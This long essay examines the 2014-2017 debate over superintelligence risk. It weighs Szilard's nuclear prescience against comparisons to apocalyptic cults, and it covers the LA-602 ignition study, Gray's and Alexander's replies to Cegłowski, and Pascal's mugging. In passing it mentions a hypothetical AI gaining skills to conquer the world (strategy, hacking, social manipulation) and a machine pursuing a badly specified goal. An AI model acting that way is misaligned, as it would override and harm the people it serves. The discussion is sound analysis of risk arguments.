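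The historian John Jenkin went further in 2011, arguing in the journal *Physics in Perspective* that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy of the nucleus, and that his denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, summarises Jenkin's argument.

Some of the evidence fits. In 1916 Rutherford told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930, at a Royal Society reception, he approached Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to Britain's defence.

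Other evidence fits badly with the idea that Rutherford was trying to hide the route to a bomb. In private, where he had no public to mislead, he told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, not to worry and said that he himself slept soundly. He argued that if atoms could disintegrate in that way, it would have happened long ago on a planet this old. And if he had wanted to keep the route secret, he would hardly have told a lecture audience in January 1936 that slow neutrons had opened up "new possibilities," if only someone could find a cheap way to produce them.

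It seems likelier that Rutherford was irritated by newspaper stories about limitless energy and privately wasn't sure enough to rule it out. In that case his mistake was smaller than the one in the anecdote. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford saw the danger and concealed it, and the lesson would be that experts' public reassurances may not reveal what they think. Either way, the public got the wrong impression. The *New York Herald Tribune* ran the headline "Atom-Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told."

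### What the secrecy achieved

Poor communication was partly responsible for Joliot-Curie's refusal, which by Katja Grace's account largely ended the first phase of Szilard's secrecy campaign. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists in New York might want to stop publishing, and that he would cable if they agreed to. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later without mentioning secrecy, and weeks passed without a cable. The French team assumed the idea had lapsed, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

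Szilard and his friends then quickly organised a pact. Fermi hated the idea but accepted that a majority was against him, and the *Physical Review* delayed the Columbia papers. A group in Washington promised to withhold its future results, and two prominent British physicists offered their support.

When the organisers finally cabled Paris, the French refused. A mistaken news report had made them think that Americans had already published the same discovery. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments. Weart judges that the campaign came "within an inch of success" before it "failed disastrously."

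Szilard did better in 1940. Fermi had measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and found that the absorption was low enough for graphite to work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but Columbia's George Pegram eventually took Szilard's side. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of.

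Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) gives this view some support by arguing that the Americans came close to ruling graphite out. If the measurement was that easy to get wrong, the correct figure would have been valuable to anyone who lacked it. But according to Ord, Soviet physicists published graphite's properties in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the countries that needed the information seem not to have noticed. The Germans might have overlooked Fermi's paper too.

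Another success gained even less time. In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. German physicists worked out the idea for themselves by July, although they never found any plutonium.

The campaign's most lasting result was a committee that checked American papers on fission before journals printed them. The physicist Gregory Breit, whom Szilard had helped to persuade, set it up in the summer of 1940, and it later grew into the secrecy system of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein considers this Szilard's most important role. But Soviet scientists noticed that famous names had disappeared from American journals and concluded that the United States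 was working on a bomb.

Szilard was also trying to speed up the American work. Hargittai credits the Einstein letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, but Wellerstein doubts that it changed the date of the bomb, and the record supports Wellerstein. For three years the programme stayed small, spending about $15 million in all. In the next three years the United States spent more than a hundred times as much. In 1941 British scientists sent over a report concluding that the United States could build a bomb, but the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The programme sped up only after Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the British project, flew over to find out what had happened.

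Szilard also helped design the first reactor, and the American government granted the basic patent on it to him and Fermi jointly. He tried to keep a dangerous technology from Germany while helping the United States build it. He is therefore a better precedent for people who think the safest course is to build AI first than for people who want to slow it down.

### How many dismissed outsiders were right?

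Even if every detail of Szilard's story favoured the proponents, a forecaster would want to know how many of the other people experts dismissed turned out to be right.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for cases like Szilard's. It defined a prescient action as a specific effort to address a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without wider scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether the effort was working. Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10, giving the most weight to how early people acted and how little feedback they had. Korzekwa included Szilard for comparison and gave him 7.24, higher than any of the new cases. The closest was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that misuse of penicillin could breed resistant bacteria, which scored 7.11. Korzekwa found no clear example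 of a prescient action, but thought six cases deserved more study.

The scores measure how closely a case resembles early work on AI risk, so a false warning can score well. *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's failed prophecy of mass starvation, scored 5.99, higher than the 1975 Asilomar conference (5.70), where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Preparations for a religious apocalypse scored 4.88, higher than Clair Patterson's well-founded campaign against leaded petrol (3.74).

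By this measure Szilard's case resembles work on AI risk more than a religious apocalypse does, which modestly supports the proponents. But the scores are rough, and the survey can't be used to estimate a base rate. Korzekwa gathered cases by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty for leads, which all favour cases people already remember.

People remember the outsiders who were right. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 outsiders and ten of them are right. Historians write about nine of those ten, because their ideas changed the world, but only about one in a hundred of the others. A reader of their books will find nine visionaries and about ten cranks, and may conclude that almost half of dismissed outsiders are right, when the true figure in this example is 1%.

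Wellerstein suggested to Grace that a visionary may just be "a crank who later turns out to be correct." Arno Brasch of the University of Berlin was an outsider in the physics of 1933 who, like Szilard, had a bold idea. In January of that year he told an audience that bombarding atoms with the usual machines wouldn't produce useful energy soon, much as Rutherford said in September. He and a colleague had been using lightning on a Swiss mountain to accelerate their particles. Lightning didn't lead to atomic power, so Brasch has been forgotten.

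The same selection effect applies to the experts. Proponents quote Rutherford because he turned out to be wrong, but by then eminent scientists had made almost every possible prediction about atomic energy. The Soviet mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably master it, perhaps soon or perhaps in a century. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected travel to the Moon to come first. Ernest Lawrence, who invented the cyclotron, replied to Rutherford in 1933 that getting energy from atoms was "purely a matter of marksmanship." Enthusiasts had also been making promises for decades. In 1900 a chemist wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. A sceptic who dismissed every such promise would have been right for almost forty years and then badly wrong.

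Szilard's place in the story also depended on uranium releasing more than one neutron per fission, which he couldn't have known in 1934. If it released only one, there would be no chain reaction. His reasoning would have been just as good, but the Admiralty's patent would have been worthless and Russell couldn't have used him as an example.

A fair count would have to start from a list made before anyone knew who was right. One such list could be the secret British patents of the 1930s, which included Szilard's. British law allowed inventors to assign patents on weapons to the Crown and have them kept secret, and a historian could check how many of these described something that later worked.

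## The few places where the two comparisons met

Between 2014 and 2017, nobody seems to have compared Szilard with the apocalyptic cults and argued that one was the better guide to superintelligence. But the people who made the two comparisons did read and answer one another, and Cegłowski, who made the religion comparison most fully, began and ended his talk with the atomic bomb.

### One page on Edge

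Lanier's piece, which refers to the end of days, and Russell's comment, which refers to Rutherford's "moonshine," are part of the same Edge discussion. Russell didn't connect the two comparisons. He answered Brooks about how long AI would take, then explained the danger of a badly chosen objective. He came closest to Lanier's charge in his title, "Of Myths and Moonshine," which combines Lanier's word "myth" with Rutherford's "moonshine."

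Edge's editor, John Brockman, had invited short comments "on, but not limited to, Lanier's piece," so Russell didn't have to go further, and his silence is poor evidence that he had no answer.

MIRI had more room in its response of 18 November but also did not discuss religion. It mentioned Lanier only in a note about killer drones. Lanier had called any AI behind such drones "of little importance," and MIRI replied that this was like saying humans rule the planet because of their bodies and not their intelligence. That is a good reply to the weakest part of Lanier's piece. MIRI may have thought that a complaint about the believers' psychology had no bearing on what a machine would do, but its response did not help readers who had found the likeness to religion striking.

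GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a charity evaluator's survey of the subject, describes the Edge discussion as broadly representative of the arguments against worrying, and finds those arguments "largely unconvincing." GiveWell's staff agreed with Russell that many critics had attacked the idea of conscious machines with nasty emotions and missed the strongest case for worry, which was about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. The verdict doesn't address Lanier's remarks about priests and pyramids. GiveWell was not a complete outsider, since it disclosed that Luke Muehlhauser, who had been running MIRI during the Edge exchange, was by then one of its research analysts.

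### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Cegłowski opened his talk with the American physicists preparing to test the first atomic bomb in 1945, when someone asked whether it would ignite the atmosphere. He rightly called this "a legitimate concern."

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. The worry was about the opposite process, fusion, in which light nuclei join. Most of the air is nitrogen, and Cegłowski showed his audience what can happen when two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough:

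N-14 + N-14 → Mg-24 + α + 17.7 MeV

When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can produce a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, releasing about as much energy as one split lithium atom did in Rutherford's laboratory. Nuclei repel one another, so nitrogen fuses only at enormous temperatures. A bomb produces such temperatures, and if the first fusions heated the surrounding air enough to make it fuse as well, the reaction could spread around the world. The physicists had to work out whether it could keep itself going, like Szilard's chain reaction.

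In Los Alamos report LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. The main loss comes from electrons, which move freely in air that hot and give off radiation whenever they swerve past a nucleus. Most of this radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the electrons radiate it away.

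Nobody had measured how readily hot nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei would react almost every time they touched, and that the fragments would deposit all their energy where the reaction happened. Even so, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. In their report, the physicists call the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor." In the passage quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, they call it disquieting that this ratio falls to about 1.6 as the starting temperature rises. At that ratio, the air would lose 160 units of energy for every 100 it gained, so it would cool and the reaction would die out.

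The factor gets that low only above a hundred billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of an exploding fission bomb. The physicists also considered a much larger bomb that heated a much larger volume of air. According to the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, this would add a further safety factor. Some of the radiation would hit electrons on its way out, take energy from them and carry off even more heat.

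### A confident check

Cegłowski's first lesson was that the physicists could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were "straightforward and fairly well understood."

The physicists were less sure than that. On Restricted Data, his blog about nuclear history, Alex Wellerstein points out that people who cite the report seldom seem to have read to the end, where it concludes that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" make further work highly desirable. The report is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Wellerstein has seen mentions of an earlier report, apparently written by Konopinski and Teller in 1943, but has never found it. He thinks the reasoning before the test was probably similar. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had then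 been extrapolating further from what they knew. Wellerstein suspects that Teller exaggerated the old uncertainty to make his new calculations about the hydrogen bomb sound more certain.

At the test, people joked about the bomb igniting the atmosphere. Fermi reportedly took bets on whether it would destroy New Mexico or the whole world. The flash was far brighter and longer than James Conant, one of the project's leaders, had expected, and for an instant he thought the atmosphere really had caught fire.

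"Since we're all attending this conference today," Cegłowski told his audience, "we know they were right." Their attendance showed that the air hadn't burned, but that would also be true if the physicists had merely been lucky. Better evidence that they were right came in 1979, when Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. They found that a reaction in the sea would require twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as the sea contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

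That study was apparently prompted by a mistaken warning, which is awkward for anyone who likes the Szilard story. In 1975 H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist in Chicago, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the atmosphere, and asked someone to redo the calculations on a modern computer. He received several rebuttals and a good deal of scorn. Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on high pressures, had worried in 1946 that an underwater test might ignite the sea, though he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. Both men warned the experts of a nuclear catastrophe and were wrong, and they belong in any count of dismissed outsiders that includes Szilard.

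Cegłowski argued that the physicists could dismiss the danger because they knew the physical laws. Later in the talk, he compared our understanding of the mind to alchemy in the seventeenth century. If he is right on both points, nobody can calculate a safety factor for AI as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did for nitrogen, and people can neither predict a runaway reaction nor rule it out. Cegłowski could fairly reply that ignorance is no reason to expect an explosion either. But his story began with experts who took a bizarre fear seriously enough to check it, which is roughly what Bostrom was asking for.

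Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had helped set up two institutes concerned with such risks, had already used the calculation in this way. Tallinn (2015), in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, called LA-602 probably the first attempt by scientists to work out whether a new technology would end humanity, and wanted AI researchers to do the same for their own work. He misdated the report to six months before the test, which makes the physicists look more orderly than they were. When Cegłowski later spoke in Zagreb, he gave no sign of knowing that the other side of the argument had cited the same calculation.

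### The danger they might have forgotten

Near the end, Cegłowski drew a second lesson from the bomb test. He compared people who worried about superintelligence while their industry built a system of surveillance to scientists at the test site who worried only about igniting the atmosphere "and forgot that they were also making nuclear weapons." The atmosphere did not ignite, but American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within four weeks of the test.

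This is the best use anyone in the debate made of nuclear history to argue against the fear of AI. Teller's views give it some support. In the same letter to Fermi, he wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, and that the bomb's danger lay "in human behavior."

However, the ignition question didn't distract the scientists from the bomb's other dangers. A few of them did the ignition calculation while thousands built the bomb, and some also thought hard about how people would use it. About seventy scientists in Chicago signed Szilard's petition, dated the day after the test, which asked the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. Matthew Gray, who wrote MIRI's reply to the talk, expected that attention to one danger of AI would probably draw attention to related ones. He gave no evidence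 for this, but Cegłowski's example doesn't count against it.

The analogy also depends on which nuclear danger stands for superintelligence. Cegłowski used the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, while Russell used the bomb itself. By 1945 anyone at Los Alamos could tell the two dangers apart, because the bomb had a working design and a calculation had indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. In 1933 both were science fiction. Advising Szilard then to forget his H. G. Wells and worry about poison gas would have sounded as sensible as Cegłowski's advice did in 2016. And if the study of the mind really was at the stage of alchemy, it was well behind the nuclear physics of 1933, and nobody could yet say which fears about AI were the exotic ones.

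The passage on alchemy comes closer to the Szilard comparison than anything else in the talk. Cegłowski imagined sending a modern chemistry textbook back to Isaac Newton. The alchemists would learn that people had found the philosopher's stone and used it to make a metal, two handfuls of which could destroy a city. He added that it would be hard to keep atomic energy from sounding mystical to them. He meant this to show how much people still have to learn about minds. But in his example a true account of a future technology also sounds like religion, and an alchemist who judged the textbook by how it sounded would have thrown it away. Cegłowski had described the visitors in robes earlier in the talk, but he didn't return to them after this example.

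### Gray's reply

MIRI published Gray's answer, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, in January 2017. It goes through the talk in twenty-two points, half on the arguments about machines and half on the outside view. It never mentions the ignition story that frames the whole talk, but it is the fullest answer any proponent gave to the religion comparison in these years.

Gray first concedes that people have a long tradition of millenarianism, and that most millenarians have been wrong and have harmed themselves by it. But he doubts that studying human psychology can teach us much about the outside world. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but someone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost money.

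Suppose a gambler in 1900 had bet a dollar at even odds against each of a hundred people who said they would soon fly, and one of them had succeeded. He would have lost one dollar and won 99, finishing $98 ahead. The policy Gray objects to is a good one unless the single miss does far more harm than all the false alarms together.

Gray makes this point with another example, Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder whose wheat is often credited with saving a billion people from starvation. If Borlaug had predicted this, Gray argues, anyone using the outside view would have dismissed him, since hardly anyone in history could truthfully say such a thing. The argument applies equally well to Borlaug and to a fool, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Gray says that missing every "first" in this way does little harm when experiments are cheap, but becomes "a fatal flaw" when they aren't.

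Borlaug is an odd example of this, because he could easily test his claims by planting the wheat and letting people look at the harvest, just as the Wrights could let people watch them fly. Nobody can safely settle an argument about superintelligence by building a superintelligence. Borlaug also did as much as anyone to prevent the mass starvation Paul Ehrlich predicted, so his career is as useful to people who distrust predictions of doom as it is to Gray.

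If we should listen to warnings because ignoring a true one could do great harm, then we should listen to every prophet of extinction, including William Miller. Cegłowski had complained about this reasoning, calling "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" the hallmark of AI alarmism. Gray therefore needs a way to tell good warnings from bad ones, and he uses a rule that Yudkowsky had named years earlier, "argument screens off authority."

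An X-ray illustrates the rule. If you can't read it, the radiologist's reputation is your best guide to whether your arm is broken. You no longer need that guide once you can read the X-ray perfectly well, because the picture already contains any information the reputation gave you about the arm. Gray applies this to two people who look like cranks, one predicting UFOs in Greenland within a hundred years and the other predicting human-level AI. Their looks are some evidence at first, but once he has heard their reasons, and only one of them has good ones, he doesn't need to give their looks much weight.

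But the rule helps only people who can judge the arguments themselves, and Cegłowski's point was that he couldn't. He had believed in the UFOs on the radio, and he thought his listeners might be no better at resisting clever people. Someone in that position can't tell a good argument from a bad one that is well put, so he can't rely on the argument in place of outside evidence. Gray recommends wading into the "messy inside-view arguments," which is sound advice for someone like Gray, but he doesn't say what a web developer like Cegłowski, who has learned to distrust his own conviction, should do instead.

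Gray answers such a person in a note, saying that even on appearances the people concerned about AI look pretty good. He lists ten researchers, including Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. The list weakens the story of the visitors in robes more than the Wright brothers example does, because it disputes that the people concerned about AI look like cultists. It is also an appeal to authority, and it appears in the same paragraph as a rule for doing without such appeals.

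He says less about "Religion 2.0." He writes that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, but medicine can do it, and that to tell them apart "you have to look at the arguments and the results." In 2017 the study of superintelligence had arguments but no results, so people could apply only the first half of this test.

Gray mentions Szilard once, in his twenty-first point, which answers Cegłowski's charge that rich believers in Silicon Valley were engaged in "AI cosplay," imitating the machine they feared. Cegłowski took from Bostrom's book a list of skills that an AI would need to conquer the world, such as strategy, hacking and social manipulation, and said that these people seemed to be working through it themselves. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. Gray doubted that people who worked on AI safety were any worse in this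 respect than other engineers. He added that spending on nuclear security and containment should not depend on "how impressed you were with Leó Szilárd's temperament."

So at the one point where a proponent used Szilard against the religion comparison, Szilard was there as a difficult man, and Rutherford was absent. Gray could have made much more of it. British physicists in the 1930s really did judge Szilard partly by outward signs, and several of the signs were ones that Cegłowski warned about. Szilard thought the fate of the world was at stake, he had got the idea from a novel, and he seemed to be after money. The danger was real all the same. (He didn't offer anyone eternal life, and the physicists also had a sound technical objection to his scheme, so the case is less tidy than a proponent might like.)

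Gray ended by listing five beliefs and said that giving up any one of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. They include the orthogonality thesis, as well as the claims that AI could improve itself with "doubling times closer to weeks than to years" and that there are strong commercial reasons to build machines that maximise an objective. None of the five is about a historical precedent. Gray invited a longer exchange to find out which ones Cegłowski rejected, but Cegłowski doesn't seem to have published a reply.

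### A forged Chesterton

Cegłowski had used an essay by Scott Alexander to explain why he distrusted clever arguments. Alexander answered him on 1 April 2017 with *G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post written as a lost manuscript by G. K. Chesterton, the English Catholic essayist who died in 1936. In the post, the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who imagined machines that evolve beyond their makers, stands in for Bostrom. Cegłowski appears as "the Polish bookmark magnate," after the bookmarking website he ran.

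Gray tried to keep AI risk and religion apart, but Alexander's Chesterton cheerfully accepts the resemblance. Cegłowski had said that there was something unpleasant about AI alarmism as a cultural phenomenon. Chesterton replies that people in Jerusalem no doubt found Jeremiah unpleasant too when he prophesied the city's fall. Jeremiah is a clever choice, because he was a religious prophet of doom whose prophecy came true. But that is also why people still read him, since his book would probably not be in the Bible if Jerusalem had survived.

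Cegłowski had also compared the imagined superintelligence to a genie. The essay answers that fairy tales often come true, since Magellan sailed further than Sinbad and aeroplanes fly higher than magic carpets. It then argues that a failed attempt is evidence that something can't be done, but a resemblance to a myth is not. It would be reasonable to argue that the Wright brothers will never fly because Leonardo da Vinci couldn't, but "it is madness to say they will never fly because Daedalus could."

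This argument works for the genie and the godlike machine, which both correspond to Daedalus, but not for the Millerites, who correspond to Leonardo because they made a real prediction that failed. Alexander may not have meant it as a strong argument, since he told a reader that the real Chesterton would have been "totally against all of this."

The essay mentions neither Szilard nor Rutherford. When proponents replied to the religion comparison, they cited the Wright brothers, perhaps because critics called the proponents' beliefs fantastic and flight is the standard example of a fantasy that came true.

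Cegłowski did respond to the essay, but on the subject of charity. He had complained that believers in superintelligence ranked it above malaria and starving children. Alexander's Chesterton replied that a doctor he knew, meaning Alexander himself, had given £7,500 to fight malaria the year before, and offered to eat his hat if the critic had done the same. The next day Alexander added a footnote saying that Cegłowski "does in fact give to charity."

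## Why neither comparison answered the other

Critics compared concern about AI risk to a cult to cast doubt on the people raising the alarm, while proponents cited Szilard to cast doubt on the people dismissing it. Both doubts can be justified, since sincere and clever people have often prophesied disasters that never came, and eminent scientists have sometimes dismissed things that then happened. The two histories don't contradict each other, which is the main reason neither side could refute the other with its own precedent.

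If that explanation is right, each side should have been able to accept the other's history without giving up any of its own argument. Three participants in the debate did roughly this, and none changed his conclusion. Gray agreed that most millenarians had been wrong. Russell granted in his Edge comment that there had been "many unconvincing arguments" for fearing AI, especially blunt uses of Moore's law. Cegłowski praised physicists for checking a fear that sounded absurd.

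The explanation fits Lanier less well. He thought the biggest threat from AI probably came from its "not actually existing," because false belief in it damaged the economy and engineering. He didn't question the believers' honesty, and said he liked many of them, as he liked many religious people. Nuclear history couldn't answer a complaint about what a belief does to society. Russell's story was also partly about how quickly a missing idea can turn up, as well as how far to trust Rutherford.

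### How much each comparison is worth

The two comparisons are about different people, but both are evidence about how likely an alarm is to be true, so a listener can combine them. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the pieces of evidence are assumed to be independent.

Suppose people raise 100,000 alarms about new dangers, and 1% of them are true. Cult-like traits accompany 40% of the true alarms and 60% of the false ones. A leading expert dismisses 60% of the true alarms and 90% of the false ones. A competent judge finds the argument sound for 60% of the true alarms but only 5% of the false ones. A listener who learns these things one after another can count the alarms that still fit:

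| What the listener learns | True alarms left | False alarms left | Chance that the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| The people raising it have cult-like traits | 400 | 59,400 | 0.7% |
| A leading expert dismisses it | 240 | 53,460 | 0.45% |
| A competent judge finds the argument sound | 144 | 2,673 | 5% |

If the judge were replaced by someone who found 60% of true alarms persuasive, as the judge does, but also half of the false ones, the last row would have 144 true alarms and 26,730 false ones. The chance that an alarm in that row was true would be only about 0.5%. This listener would be just as convinced as the judge by the same argument, but would learn almost nothing about whether the alarm was true.

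The usual measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 60 to 5, or 12, for the judge's approval and 60 to 50, or 1.2, for the persuadable listener's. The cult-like traits and the expert's dismissal each have a ratio of two thirds, so each is weak evidence against the alarm.

In this example the critics are right that cult-like traits count against an alarm, and the proponents are right that experts dismiss most true alarms, but neither point matters much. If the proponents persuaded the listener to ignore the expert completely, the chance that the alarm is true would rise from 0.45% to 0.7%. Rutherford's mistake can only remove a reason for doubt. The listener's ability to judge the argument changes that chance by a factor of about ten.

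Real evidence is rarely independent. Some of the British physicists who were unenthusiastic about Szilard disliked his patents and his secrecy. If an expert dismisses an alarm only because its supporters look like cranks, a listener who has already noticed that they look like cranks learns nothing from the dismissal, and the chance stays at 0.7%. A judge who shares a house with the people raising the alarm isn't independent of them either.

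The starting figure of 1% is also arbitrary, since nobody has a usable base rate. If the listener starts at 10%, approval from the competent judge leads to 37%, and approval from the persuadable listener leads to just under 6%. Both results are much higher than with a 1% start, but the gap between the two listeners is still the largest factor in the calculation.

### Can the listener judge the argument?

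This was the real disagreement between Cegłowski and Gray. Cegłowski took his side from *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex. Alternative histories had convinced Alexander, including one by Immanuel Velikovsky, who thought Venus had once been a comet. Alexander reasoned that if a false argument sounds as convincing to him as a true one, being convinced isn't evidence, and he should keep his original opinion. In the example above, 60% of false alarms would persuade him, so he would stay at 0.45% however good the argument sounded.

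Cegłowski wanted to give his audience some of this resistance, and told them he had described a machine takeover to "vaccinate you against it." He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers," because people could build long chains of abstract reasoning about it that no experiment could test. He thought anyone who felt confident in preposterous conclusions reached this way shouldn't be running a culture.

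Gray objected with a story about two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and another who says that 2 + 2 = 5. You can mock either for being a clown, but the objection that the claim implies 0 = 1 works only against the second, since subtracting 2 twice from each side of 2 + 2 = 5 leaves 0 = 1. Gray thought a useful argument should work better against falsehoods than against truths, and he distrusted the outside view because people can so easily use it against a correct but unusual opinion.

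This is a good principle, and it restates the likelihood ratio. But it doesn't rule out the outside view, because if clowns get their sums wrong more often than other people do, the costume is some evidence. Gray allowed that looking like a crank should count a little. Cegłowski's best reply is that the costume may be all that some listeners have to go on, since someone who can't subtract can't check the proof that 0 = 1.

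Gray's best reply is that helplessness applies to both sides of an argument. The rebuttals convinced Alexander as easily as the books had. A listener who can't judge the case for superintelligence can't judge Cegłowski's objections to it either, and so should keep their earlier opinion rather than become less worried.

The vaccine has a similar problem. It is worth having if it cuts the share of false alarms that persuade people from 50% to 5% and leaves the share of true ones at 60%, but to do that it would have to make them competent judges. If it only makes them stubborn, so that 6% of true alarms and 5% of false ones persuade them, the likelihood ratio is still 1.2. They are no better at telling true alarms from false, and they now miss 94% of the true ones.

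Alexander applied the lesson more narrowly than Cegłowski. He still trusted his reason on most subjects and gave up on it mainly in fields that he knew little about and that were notorious for deceptive arguments. He also thought that people who never learn to distrust their reason in this way are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. Szilard, who took a novel about atomic bombs seriously, was plainly one of these people.

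The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, defends a kind of closed-mindedness in more detail. He argues that people can sometimes know a conclusion is false even though they can't find the mistake in the argument for it. Zeno argued in ancient Greece that motion is impossible, and a shopper who can't fault the argument still knows he walked to the shop. An amateur's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that there isn't one. But this defense applies to people who already know the conclusion is false, as the shopper does. In 2016 nobody was in a position to know that superintelligence would never arrive or would be safe.

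A listener who can't judge an argument can try to rely on someone else's judgment, as Alexander did when he decided to believe professors of archaeology. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested what a novice can check when two experts disagree: how they argue, what other experts think, who has better credentials, who has an interest in the outcome and, most usefully, whose past claims have proved right. In the argument over superintelligence, Russell and Brooks both had excellent credentials, their colleagues were divided, and experts had no better record than amateurs at predicting when human-level AI would come. These checks would therefore have given a novice little help in deciding whom to believe.

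Gray admitted that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem." He quoted Yudkowsky's advice to make ideas precise enough, if necessary by imagining a computer with unlimited power, that other people can write them on a whiteboard and say the ideas are wrong. This is a fair answer to the charge about string theory, provided that the group invites outsiders to criticize its ideas.

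The terms "inside view" and "outside view" made this harder to see. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay about deferring to other people's opinions, points out that someone can use a reference class in his own thinking without deferring to anybody. Cegłowski's listener does this at the door. He distrusts his judgment of the visitors' argument, but he still relies on his own judgment that robes and speaking in unison are signs of a cult. That second judgment may well be better, since most people have more experience of odd strangers than of arguments about UFOs.

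The blog Bayesian Investor, in a review of one of Yudkowsky's books, described him as "a bit overboard in attacking the outside view." The reviewer accepted that people misuse the outside view to reject theory, and admitted occasionally doing so himself. But he thought Yudkowsky's complaints about reference class tennis showed that Yudkowsky was too confident he understood his opponents.

### Pascal's mugging

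The two sides also disagreed about how large a chance of disaster has to be before it deserves attention. Russell asked only for a convincing argument that the chance was "more-than-infinitesimal." Cegłowski thought people could use astronomical stakes as a "parlor trick" to talk themselves into strange behaviour. He said people living under communism had heard the same reasoning as an excuse for why everything was always broken. They were told they had to fix the world first, and a comfortable daily life would follow.

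Philosophers call the trick Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky named it in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), where a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill a vast number of simulated people. The threat works on anyone who maximises expected value, which means choosing the action whose possible outcomes have the highest total value when each is weighted by its probability. A few symbols can express a number of victims so large that paying has the higher expected value even if the threat is almost certainly false. Yudkowsky had no solution. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he worried that an AI system might pay.

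Bostrom (2009) retold the problem with smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres. That money is worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, so he expects to gain 100 happy days by giving up one. He can't find a mistake in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

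*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on Less Wrong, argues that Pascal's doubt should stop growing with the size of the mugger's promise once magic is involved. A man who really had unlimited magic could deliver a quadrillion days as easily as a million, so Pascal should mostly doubt the magic. This is an objection to the philosopher Peter Baumann's general reply to the mugger, which is that a bigger promise is less believable. Pascal says the same himself when the mugger first offers him ordinary money.

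Refusing to pay on principle also has a drawback. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved that every theory of how to value risky choices has at least one of three flaws: it recommends giving up any sure good for a tiny enough chance of a huge one, it recommends passing up any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

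Whether fear of AI is a mugging depends on how likely the catastrophe is. About seven billion people were alive in 2014, so even the persuadable listener's 0.5% chance of their all dying amounts to 35 million expected deaths, which is serious without counting future generations. At one chance in a quadrillion, the expected number of deaths is 0.000007, and only the trillions of future lives in Bostrom's book could make the risk matter. Cegłowski's objection therefore works against someone whose argument needs those future lives, but not against someone who thinks the chance is anywhere near 0.5%.

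Russell's wording is careless, because even one in a quadrillion is more than infinitesimal. He presumably meant a chance large enough for engineers to worry about, and he asked only that AI researchers make safety part of their work. But he should have named a number. Yudkowsky later said that people worried about extinction shouldn't argue from tiny chances at all.

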